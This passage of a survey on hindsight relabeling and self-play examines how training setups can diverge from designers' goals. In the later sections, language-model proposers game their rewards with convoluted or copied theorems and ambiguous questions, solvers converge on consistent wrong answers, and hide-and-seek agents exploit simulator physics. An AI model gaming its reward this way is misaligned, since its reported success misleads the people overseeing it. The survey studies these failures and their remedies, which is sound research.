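An agent trained by imitation also learns nothing from missing its original goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) calls this the central limitation of the approach and adds negative feedback, so that the agent also learns what its actions failed to achieve. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) keep what the robot saw and replace what it did with the action a later policy would choose, but only when several later versions of the policy agree. A tomato-picking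 robot trained this way succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a robot trained on the human corrections alone. This method changes the actions instead of the goals, and it needs a person to supply the corrections.

### What imitating success does solve

Imitation is safer if the program copies only attempts that reached their own goal. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studied this practice, which is also common in training language models. Let $\pi_0$ be the old policy, $Q(s,a)$ the chance of success after action $a$, and $V(s)$ the average chance of success in state $s$. By Bayes' rule, the actions in successful attempts follow the policy

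$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Russo proved that this policy exactly solves a constrained optimization problem, which is to make the largest first-order improvement in the success rate within a limited distance of the old policy. The distance is measured by the $\chi^2$ divergence, which heavily penalizes giving much weight to actions that the old policy rarely took. The data determine the limit through what Russo calls action influence, the variance of $Q(s,a)$ across the old policy's actions divided by $V(s)^2$. At every state, the action influence equals both the size of the policy change and the relative improvement from switching to the new policy's action.

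Suppose the parcel robot takes the chute on half its trips and walks on the rest, and walking always works. It succeeds on 55 percent of trips, and the chute accounts for 1 in 11 of those successes. Copying the successes therefore cuts its use of the chute from 50 to 9 percent and raises its success rate to 92 percent. This relative gain of 67 percent equals the action influence, 0.67.

Suppose the program instead copies every trip that ended at the bakery, whatever its original goal. The robot walks to the bakery only when that is its goal, but the chute also drops it there on trips to the other nine places. If all ten goals are equally common, half of the trips that end at the bakery used the chute. Copying them leaves the robot using the chute half the time, so it learns nothing. Unlike the first program, which counted the chute's failures as failures, this one relabels them as successes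 at other goals.

The two papers are consistent. Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that imitation does at least as well as the averaged policy, but imitation can still do worse than the policy that was already pursuing the goal. Russo's guarantee covers a single definition of success and compares the new policy with the one that produced the attempts.

Exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate, but it may barely raise it. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5 percent of the time and another 50.5 percent, and the old policy chooses them equally often. One round of conditioning raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the gain from always choosing the better action. The designer can detect this problem because the policy hardly changes.

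The guarantee also depends on how the designer defines success. When rewards vary in size, designers often have the robot copy only attempts whose total reward exceeds a threshold. Russo shows that this can speed up improvement but may favor the wrong policy. For example, if a safe route always earns 8 and a risky one earns 10 or 0 with equal chances, copying only attempts that earn at least 9 teaches the robot to take the risky route, which averages only 5.

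### The goal description is also a specification

Relabeling needs a rule that maps each state to the goal it achieves. In the arm experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, this rule returned only the object's position. An attempt succeeded if the box ended within 7 centimeters of its target, whichever side was up. In the pushing task, the arm learned a mixture of pushing and rolling. Rolling is acceptable for a wooden block but not for a box of eggs, and a designer who wants the box to stay upright has to include that in the goal.

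A sparse reward without relabeling can leave out the same things. But relabeling gives the designer a reason to keep the goal description short, because a clumsy attempt is less likely to come close to a goal with many details. Matthews and colleagues point out that hindsight experience replay also assumes that each state achieves exactly one goal. Many everyday goals don't fit this assumption. Many arrangements of a room satisfy "fold the laundry", and the same room may satisfy several other requests.

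In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) treat relabeling as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behavior what reward an agent was trying to maximize. They show that the usual rule, relabeling an attempt with its final state, is the right inference if the reward forbids ending anywhere but the goal and ignores everything else. They write that this reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about". Under it, a robot that damages three fences on the way to the bakery does as well as one that keeps to the path.

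A goal described as a place also doesn't specify whether the agent has to stop there. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, count an attempt as successful only if the object stays at its goal. In their setup, the attempt continues after the agent arrives, and the agent loses reward at every step it spends away from the goal. Value estimates can therefore distinguish stopping at the goal from passing through it. Imitation doesn't make this distinction, because it copies whatever the agent did as it passed through.

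Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Distance-Conditioned Object Transport for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation from a Single Motion Clip*, measured the effect on a simulated humanoid robot. They had one recorded motion for each of four ways to move an object, and they wanted the robot to move the object any distance up to the recorded one. In the carrying motion, the robot carries a box 1.44 meters and puts it down. Halfway there, it is still walking with the box in the air, so relabeling this moment as a successful delivery at 0.72 meters provides no example of putting a box down at that distance.

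They trained policies by imitation on three kinds of data and tested each policy 300 times at each of ten distances for every motion. The table gives the error as a fraction of the distance in the recording.

| Training data | Average distance error | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Original motion | 0.28 | 14.3% |
| Original motion plus relabeled partial motions | 0.44 | 15.2% |
| Motions with the ending moved to shorter distances | 0.15 | 9.1% |

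Relabeling increased the distance error for all four ways of moving the object. To get the results in the last row, Hwang and colleagues cut the motion short and attached the recorded ending, in which the robot finishes the task. They replayed the result in a simulator, discarded failed attempts and, as before, relabeled the rest with the distance the object had actually moved. Most of the improvement came from the new behavior rather than the labels. In a separate comparison on the same motions, the error was 0.17 with the intended distance as the label and 0.16 with the actual distance.

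The study also shows that a policy can score well on distance without learning the task. In the carrying task, a policy trained by another method had not learned to lift the box, but it missed the box's intended position by an average of no more than 5 percent of the recorded distance.

### Relabeling with language models

One of these problems does not arise when a language model only writes text. Each new word is added to the words before it, so the model's choice of words fully determines the resulting text. As Russo notes, copying successful answers then does not depend on luck in the environment.

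The new label can still be wrong. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) modifies the problem so that a wrong answer becomes correct, and reports faster learning and higher accuracy. If a model answers 35 to $3 + 4 \times 5$ because it added first, its work is correct for $(3+4) \times 5$. But if it wrote $4 \times 5 = 25$, changing the question to match the final number would leave a false step in the training data. So whether relabeling teaches good arithmetic depends on checking the steps as well as the result.

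Xu and colleagues face a similar risk with robots that follow instructions. When a robot fails at a task it can't yet do, they relabel the attempt with an instruction for what it did accomplish, hoping that skill will carry over to the original task. A video model generates the new instructions, and if it labels tape beside the bowl as tape in the bowl, training will reward the robot for missing the bowl.

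When a language model acts on websites or other software, chance can matter again, since the same click may have different results. *RELACE* (2026) uses hindsight without replacing the task. After each attempt, successful or not, it gives a frozen copy of the model the final observation and measures how this changes the probability of each action the model took. If the probabilities were accurate, this method would account for luck correctly. In the earlier example, the probability that the robot took the chute falls from 50 to 9 percent once we know that it reached its own goal. But *RELACE* gets its probabilities from the language model, and they may not correctly reflect how much of the outcome was luck.

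*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabeled attempts to build a store of written advice for agents. Relabeling changes the mix from half successes to about two-thirds, as would happen if the program kept each failure and also added a copy labeled as a success. The paper reports higher success rates on all its benchmarks and says that enough failures remain to prevent overconfidence. It also says that running the agent again on a relabeled task may not reproduce the original attempt, which it considers a useful source of variety. A second run can also help show whether the first result was luck. If the parcel robot reached the bakery by the chute, a second trip down the chute would end there only one time in ten.

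## Self-play in games and the opponent as part of the task

In self-play, copies of the agent serve as its opponents or partners, so the training distribution changes as the agent learns. (In some systems, one copy instead writes problems for another to solve.) Let $u(\pi, o)$ be the score that policy $\pi$ can expect against opponent $o$. If opponents come from a distribution $\mu$, training tries to maximize

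$$J_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\,[u(\pi, o)].$$

Win-or-lose scoring determines $u$ but not $\mu$, since the rules of chess are the same whether the opponent is a beginner or a grandmaster. In self-play, the training process supplies $\mu$, which may consist of the agent's latest copy, a sample of its past copies or a league of the strongest ones.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) treats the choice of training opponents as a design decision. Its poker agent trains on games against three pools of opponents: a league of strong players, some deliberately flawed ones, and its own past versions. The flawed players are included so that the agent learns to exploit bad play. With different opponents, the same rules and reward could favor a different policy.

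### A best reply and its weakness

Suppose a game of rock-paper-scissors gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the opponent plays rock 40 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 30 percent. Paper wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 30 percent, so it earns 0.1 per round on average. Rock earns 0 and scissors earns −0.1. The best reply is to play paper every time, but an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

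The table compares three strategies. The last column assumes the opponent knows how often the player chooses each move, but not what the next move will be.

| Strategy | Against 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | Against someone who has noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.10 | −1 |
| Paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| Each move one-third of the time | 0 | 0 |

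The best strategy depends on what fraction of opponents notice. If fewer than 1 in 21 do, always playing paper has the highest average. Between 1 in 21 and 1 in 6, the mixture of paper and rock is best, and above 1 in 6, playing each move equally often is best.

In rock-paper-scissors, self-play against only the latest copy may never settle on an equilibrium. The best reply to paper is scissors, to scissors is rock, and to rock is paper. Each new copy therefore beats the one before it in every round, but after three steps the agent is back where it started. An agent that replies to the average of all past play does better, because that average approaches the equilibrium of one-third for each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that idealized forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium.

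### The equilibrium guarantee

Self-play has its best claim to faithfulness in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by switching alone. Let $\pi^*$ and $o^*$ be such a pair, and let $v$, the value of the game, be the first player's expected score when they meet. The second player cannot gain by abandoning $o^*$, and in a zero-sum game this means that no switch can push the first player's score below $v$. Therefore

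$$u(\pi^*, o) \ge v \ \text{ for every } o, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad J_\mu(\pi^*) \ge v \ \text{ for every } \mu.$$

The designer doesn't need to know who the opponents will be. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0, and playing each move one-third of the time scores 0 on average against any opponent. In Go, where there are normally no draws, an equilibrium player assigned a random color wins at least half its games on average against any opponent.

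An equilibrium strategy guarantees only a minimum, so it may still win less than it could. The equal mixture earns nothing from the opponent who overplays rock, while always playing paper earns 0.1. The equilibrium is faithful to the designer's goal if the goal is an agent that nobody can beat on average. But a designer who wants to win as much as possible from a particular group of people may do better with another policy, and has to describe those people.

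Practical self-play reaches an equilibrium only approximately. The remaining gap is the policy's exploitability,

$$\epsilon(\pi) = v - \min_o u(\pi, o),$$

which is how far below the value its worst opponent can push it. The guarantee then weakens to $J_\mu(\pi) \ge v - \epsilon(\pi)$. For this to be useful, training has to make $\epsilon$ small, which requires good replies even to strategies that the agent's own copies never play. The designer must also deploy the policy that converged. In the rock-paper-scissors example, that is the average of past play, not the latest reply.

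A policy can beat other strong players and still be highly exploitable. Researchers usually estimate exploitability by freezing the policy and training a new opponent against it. This gives only a lower bound, since a better opponent may exist. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for a card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against opponents trained to exploit them. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers trained only one such opponent for each defense.

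### Why the guarantee does not extend to cooperation

Suppose two parcel robots meet in a passage and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium with the highest possible score. A robot trained with copies of itself will learn one of them, more or less by chance. If it then meets a robot that learned the other, they block each other every time. This failure cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where strategies from different equilibria still earn the value of the game when played against each other.

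Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain the difference by considering what happens when a person makes a mistake. In their competitive example, the agent chooses a move that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person replies badly. In their cooperative example, the agent aims for a shared reward of 8, but the person doesn't play as expected and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

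Games with mixed interests have a similar problem. Suppose the passage is so narrow that one robot has to wait. If one insists on going first and the other yields, the first gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist or both yield, each gets 0. A robot trained with partners that yield learns to insist and gets 2, but it gets 0 when it meets another robot that insists. A robot can guarantee itself an average of at most two-thirds, by insisting one-third of the time. That average is less than either robot gets when one insists and the other yields.

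### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in visits per move. Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones. Its training used about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

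The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet it loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it into a type of position that KataGo misjudges. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the decisive loss.

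People can exploit the same weakness. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Most likely, KataGo's copies seldom exploited this kind of position, so training did little to teach the network to judge it correctly. The reward and the simulator were not at fault, because KataGo trained to win under the rules it later played by, and a computer can simulate a Go board exactly. An equilibrium policy would have been faithful to the goal of winning, but training did not come close enough to one. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a failure of result.

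KataGo's developers responded by changing the training distribution. AlphaZero, on which KataGo's method is based, starts every self-play game from an empty board. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), KataGo already started some games from randomly altered positions. This resembles how Florensa and colleagues moved their robots' starting points. From December 2022, the developers also started 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-written examples of the weakness, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

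In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others. One of the others alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained or retrained against each version.

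| Version of the Go program | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 10 million visits | 72% |
| Trained on hand-written positions | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The defenses worked against the attacks used in training. The version trained on hand-written positions no longer lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which took 8 percent of the defense's compute, the adversary won 92 percent of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in this version. After nine rounds of attack and defense, the final program beat all eight earlier adversaries, but a separate adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's training compute, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. That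 adversary won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did make attacks harder.

The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause. They suggest that self-play is a likely remaining explanation, because an agent whose only opponent chooses moves the same way may stop exploring. But they trained every program largely by self-play, so their experiments cannot separate its effect from a more general limitation of neural networks. As possible remedies, they name methods that train a varied population of opponents or aim more directly at an equilibrium, but they did not test these in Go.

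Two reports from 2026 illustrate that a Go program can be very strong in ordinary play and still be exploitable. ifeng's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that in July the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone head start and KataGo limited to 20 seconds per move. ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that in August the former champion Ke Jie said people can exploit a blind spot to beat the best Go programs, even while giving the program nine stones. Ke was speaking on a livestream rather than reporting a controlled test, but his claim matches the nine-stone win that Wang and colleagues documented.

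### Partners that understand only each other

Carroll and colleagues studied cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points for each soup. Some of the five kitchen layouts were so cramped that the cooks easily bumped into each other, and others required them to divide the work.

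Some agents trained by self-play, some in a population of three agents that played with one another, and some with a model of human play. All of them also received shaping rewards that fell to zero during training. The researchers then tested the agents with a second model of human play. They had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, and they built the first model from about half of these games and the second from the rest.

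The agents trained by self-play or in a population scored very well with partners like themselves. When paired with the human model used for testing, they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. Agents trained with a different human model did much better, and an agent trained with the test model did better still. The reward and the kitchen were the same for all of them, so the choice of training partner was probably the main cause of the differences.

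The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of agent. Agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other kinds in three layouts and about as well as the better of the two in the other layouts. Their overall advantage was statistically significant over both self-play ($p = 0.01$) and population training ($p < 0.01$). The researchers had excluded 41 games, many because the person was not trying to cooperate. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$). The effect was weaker than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

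Carroll and colleagues describe some of those habits. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one, and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents expected everyone to move in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Unlike the Go failure, these are failures of the objective, because the best policy for playing with a copy of the agent can be a poor one for playing with a person.

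Another possible explanation is that the human model acted less predictably than a self-play partner, so its trainees experienced a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main reason, because population training should also have provided variety. In addition, an agent that replanned at every step, and so could handle any situation, still did badly when it expected an ideal partner. But they accept that training on a much wider range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

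In most kitchen layouts, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to cook well, because they could rely on the model to earn the points. On four of the five layouts, the researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the human model. Self-play was the first stage of a curriculum that ended closer to the deployment distribution.

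Later work tried to make the training partners more varied. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, trains an agent with a pool of partners that have learned different ways of playing well. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how this can fail when a person dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The agent ignored the person's choice and added onions, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. The paper recommends including partners whose preferences are not optimal for the game's reward, but the designer still has to specify which preferences people might have.

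*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains agents to handle several conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to exceed the average score of people playing with an expert human partner ($p = 0.045$), an encouraging result, though the statistical evidence is modest. *CooT* (2025) instead trains an agent to adapt to a new partner during play, which reduces the need to predict every partner's habits in advance.

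### Hide-and-seek and the simulator's physics

The hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues had suitable opponents and a simple reward, but they learned to exploit the simulator. At each moment, the hiding team received 1 if all its members were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each game, the hiders could prepare while the seekers could not move, and neither team was rewarded for hiding or seeking. The researchers also subtracted 10 points from agents that went too far outside the play area, so even this reward included a correction for unwanted behavior.

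After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps away and lock them in place. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes and ride them to the shelters. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along without touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well.

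This was a fault in the simulator. Riding a box helped the seekers see the hiders, which earned them reward, and it was a sensible strategy under the simulated physics. It is legitimate if the designers wanted a team that wins a computer game, but useless if they wanted skills that would work with real boxes. Nothing in the reward discourages it.

Competition makes such exploits more likely to matter, because a small error in the physics can decide a game. It also pushes the other team to find a defense, but that does not make the physics more realistic. Small teams of hiders often didn't have time to lock every box, so the defense did not always work. Baker and colleagues also report that hiders used boxes as shields while running out of the play area, and list preventing such exploits as a problem for future research.

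The levels also affected what the agents learned, even though the reward for hiding and seeking was the same in every case. With random walls, boxes, team sizes and starting positions, the agents went through all six stages of strategy. They went through four when the walls were removed but the other variation was kept, and only two with no walls and a fixed arrangement.

In another game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them behind boxes. This protected the food without exploiting a physics error. The rules allowed the hiders to move the seekers, and neither the reward nor the rules required a fort.

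Baker and colleagues hoped that competition would also teach skills useful outside the game. On three of five tests of memory and object handling, agents that had first trained on hide-and-seek did somewhat better than agents that started from scratch or had first trained to explore. But on the object-handling tests, agents from the first stage of hide-and-seek, before they had learned to use any tools, did about as well as agents from later stages, so getting better at the game did not reliably improve general skill at handling objects.

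## Self-play in which a model writes its own tasks

In another kind of self-play, one copy of a language model (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) solves them. Often a single model plays both roles with different prompts. A board game supplies its own positions, but a model learning to reason needs problems with known answers, which people usually have to write. A model that writes its own problems could in principle keep practicing at the right level throughout training.

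The proposer writes the tasks that the solver trains on, so it controls the training distribution. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) describes one such system as ordinary training on checked answers, with tasks drawn from a distribution that the proposer creates. Unlike a fixed curriculum, the proposer learns to increase a reward of its own.

### One round of Absolute Zero

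Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained models this way on programming puzzles, starting from a single trivial program that returns its own input. In one type of puzzle, the solver predicts the output of a program. In the other two, it finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits some examples. A round with the first type works as follows:

1. The model, as proposer, sees a few earlier puzzles and writes a new program and an input. For example, the program might return the largest sum of two neighboring numbers in a list, and the input might be 3, 9, 4, 8.
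2. The training software runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing or use forbidden packages. It then runs the program again and rejects it if the output differs. Here both runs return 13, which becomes the correct answer.
3. The software stores the puzzle, so that later rounds can use it as an example or as practice.
4. The model, as solver, sees the program and the input and predicts the output. It earns 1 for answering 13. (A wrong answer earns −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1.)
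5. The software has the solver attempt the puzzle several times and calculates the proposer's reward from the share of successes, $\bar r$. The reward is $1 - \bar r$, except that it is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.
6. Training updates the model on both rewards.

With eight attempts, a puzzle that the solver gets right twice earns the proposer 0.75, and one that it gets right six times earns 0.25. If the solver's chance of success is $p$ on each of $n$ attempts, the proposer can expect

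$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n.$$

The first term is the failure rate, and the second removes the cases in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at 0.65, when the solver succeeds about 26 percent of the time. The proposer is therefore rewarded most for puzzles that the current solver usually fails but sometimes solves.

With this method, a coding model with 7 billion parameters improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on math benchmarks, although it practiced only on programming puzzles it wrote itself. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

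### The proposer's reward is a new reward

The second premise of the case against shaping, that self-play does not change the reward function, holds in Absolute Zero for the solver's reward for a correct answer. But the designers also had to invent a reward for the proposer, and a proposer can earn it without teaching the solver anything.

If the software ran each program only once, the proposer could write a program that puts four words into a Python set and returns whichever comes first. Python may order the set differently on each run, so the recorded answer would depend on chance. A solver that guesses evenly among the four words would be right a quarter of the time, which is close to the success rate that earns the proposer the most reward. Running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ would remove about three-quarters of these puzzles.

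Proposers can also exploit their reward while writing valid problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied models that write and prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Over long training runs, the proposer learned to write artificially complicated theorems that did not help the solver improve. Bailey and colleagues therefore gave the model a third role, scoring each new theorem on its relevance to unsolved target theorems and on how clean and natural it is. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) address the same problem with a proposer that seeks a more diverse set of theorems.

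The risk is greater when no program can check the answers. R-Zero, an earlier system, counts the solver's most common answer as correct. When Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran it for *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the questions quickly became less varied and then much longer. They also became harder, but Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their length and consider it a form of reward hacking.

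Showing the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time kept the length and variety of its questions stable. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 percent for R-Zero. The solver also trained on the pool of about 11,600 problems that supplied the examples, so better questions may account for only part of the gain.

### Questions with more than one right answer

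In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models that answer questions by searching an encyclopedia. The proposer starts with an answer, such as a person's name, searches for related facts and writes a question that should lead to that answer. The solver must then search for the answer, and the proposer's reward rises the more often the solver fails. Lu and colleagues point out that the proposer could get a high reward just by writing incorrect questions.

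They therefore check each question before the solver trains on it. The solver must answer using only the documents that the proposer found, without searching for others. If it fails, the software discards the question.

This check has a loophole, because a question can have one answer in a few documents and many answers elsewhere. After reading five biographies, for example, the proposer could ask who was born first. Lu and colleagues document a case in which the proposer's entire question was "Temptations singer" and the intended answer was Otis Williams, a founder of the group. In one attempt, the solver answered David Ruffin, who also sang with the Temptations, and was marked wrong. The reward was still 1 for matching the stored answer, but that rule now penalized a correct answer.

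Lu and colleagues added unrelated documents to the check to make it harder for such questions to pass as valid. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three benchmarks of general questions and four that require combining several facts.

| Training | General questions | Questions combining several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5% | 36.7% |
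| Check with the proposer's documents only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Check with 4 unrelated documents added | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| Check with 7 unrelated documents added | 57.8% | 35.9% |

Without the check, self-play produced a model barely better than the untrained one. Too many unrelated documents made the check less reliable. The system also uses a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, so it is easier to fool than a system that checks answers by running a program.

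### What happens without the filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the filter and the rewards separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks. One was to predict the output of Python programs, as in Absolute Zero. The other was the same task in a small invented language with 15 operations, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. The Python filter admitted a puzzle only if its program ran and gave the same output twice.

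Some solvers earned a reward for matching the true output, and others for giving consistent answers. The model answered each puzzle 16 times, and under the consistency reward, an answer that appeared 12 times earned 0.75 whether or not it was correct. The proposer's reward was the solver's failure rate, measured against either the true output or the output that the proposer claimed. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training in all seven configurations. Before training, accuracy was about 14 percent on Python and 53 percent on the small language.

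| Filter | Basis of proposer's reward | Basis of solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
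| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Solvers learned both tasks with the filter on, even when they were never rewarded for the true output. Without it, every Python run collapsed. Python solvers rewarded for the true output failed because the training data filled up with programs whose output was unstable. The small language has no such programs, so there these solvers stayed near their starting level. Solvers rewarded for agreement got worse on both tasks, because a model can earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. On Python, the gap between their reward and their true accuracy approached its maximum within about 200 steps.

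Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their results support this for the rewards they tested, but their formula gave the proposer the full reward for puzzles the solver never solved. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such puzzles, and they did not test whether that rule would slow the collapse. The filter also has to run the programs, so it relies on the same source of truth as a good reward does.

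They also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, the Python run collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used true outputs. They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs and that the solver's answers converged sooner on them, whether right or wrong.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Both Python runs ended near zero, and on the small language the solver ended up more accurate when the proposer had access to true outputs (38 percent compared with 18). The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous puzzles. The results do show that giving the proposer true answers does not protect a solver whose own reward doesn't depend on them.

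In another test on Python, Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that the filter would have rejected, and based neither role's reward on true outputs. Accuracy was 67 percent with a strict filter, 65 percent when 20 percent of the bad programs got through, and only 0.4 percent when 40 percent did. Even at 40 percent, the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so a designer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. The problem was visible earlier in the training data, where the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 when 5 percent of the bad programs got through.

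Even with a strict filter, the solver's progress stalled late in training, when fewer than 1 in 100 proposals entered the training data. Relaxing the filter did not help. In one run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5 percent of the bad programs. By step 500 accuracy was 48 percent, compared with 69 percent under a strict filter. A run that let through 5 percent from the beginning had lost almost no accuracy, so some of this difference may be chance.

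### Rewarding problems for what they teach

A filter of this kind can check whether a puzzle has a definite answer, but not whether solving it helps with what the designer wants. Two puzzles with the same success rate may exercise different skills. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore adds a set of reference problems that represent the target ability, and rewards the proposer for puzzles that push the solver in the same direction as the reference problems do.

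For each puzzle that the solver sometimes gets right, the software takes a correct solution and calculates the gradient $g$ of the solver's loss on it. This gradient determines how training on that solution would change the model's parameters. The software does the same for the reference solutions to get $g_{\text{ref}}$. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

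The reward is 1 if practice on the puzzle would change the parameters in the same direction as practice on the reference problems, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. For a small training step, the loss on the reference problems falls in proportion to $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$. Dividing this product by the lengths of the two gradients prevents the proposer from raising its reward just by writing puzzles with large gradients.

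In the coding experiment, the proposer wrote programming puzzles and never saw the 32 math problems used as references. Average accuracy was 58.4 percent on coding and 50.4 percent on math, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 percent under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

In the theorem-proving experiment, the reference was instead the solver's proof of an existing theorem. The proposer saw that theorem and had to write a new one. The easiest way to match a theorem's gradient is to repeat the theorem, and by iteration 75, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt. In a separate check at iteration 39, about 78 percent were identical to it apart from names and spacing. Lean had verified the proofs of all these copies, and the solver's reward had not changed.

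The remedy was to multiply the reward by $1 - J$, where $J$ is the share of distinct words and symbols that the two statements have in common. A theorem that shares nine-tenths of them keeps a tenth of its reward. From iteration 60 on, fewer than 0.5 percent of proposals were near-copies. The solver then needed 40 percent less computing time to prove as many target theorems as it had under the difficulty reward. By the end, the new reward and the difficulty reward had produced nearly equal totals, 2,031 and 2,010 of 3,323 theorems, in one run each. Rewarding novelty without the gradient term did worse than the difficulty reward.

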